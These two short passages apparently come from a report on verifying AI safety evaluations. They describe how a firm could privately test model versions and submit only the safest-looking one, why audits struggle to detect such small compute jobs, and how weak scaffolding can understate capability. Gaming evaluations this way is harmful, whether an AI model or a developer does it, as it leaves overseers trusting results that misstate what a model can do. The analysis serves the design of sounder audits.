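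The firm can still copy its model and try similar questions on its own computers. It might test several versions this way and submit only the one that looks safest. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for nearly all of the firm's computing power. Brundage and colleagues describe a level 3 audit that can find large hidden training runs, but a private test uses far less computing power. Only their level 4 audit aims to detect jobs that small, and they judged it infeasible in January 2026.

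Secure hardware could at least record how many attempts the testers allowed and which tools they gave the model, but this record would not show how skilfully they tested it. For example, a flawless proof of GPT-4 Turbo's original CyberSecEval 2 result would have confirmed a score of 5%, even though the model could reach 71% with better scaffolding.
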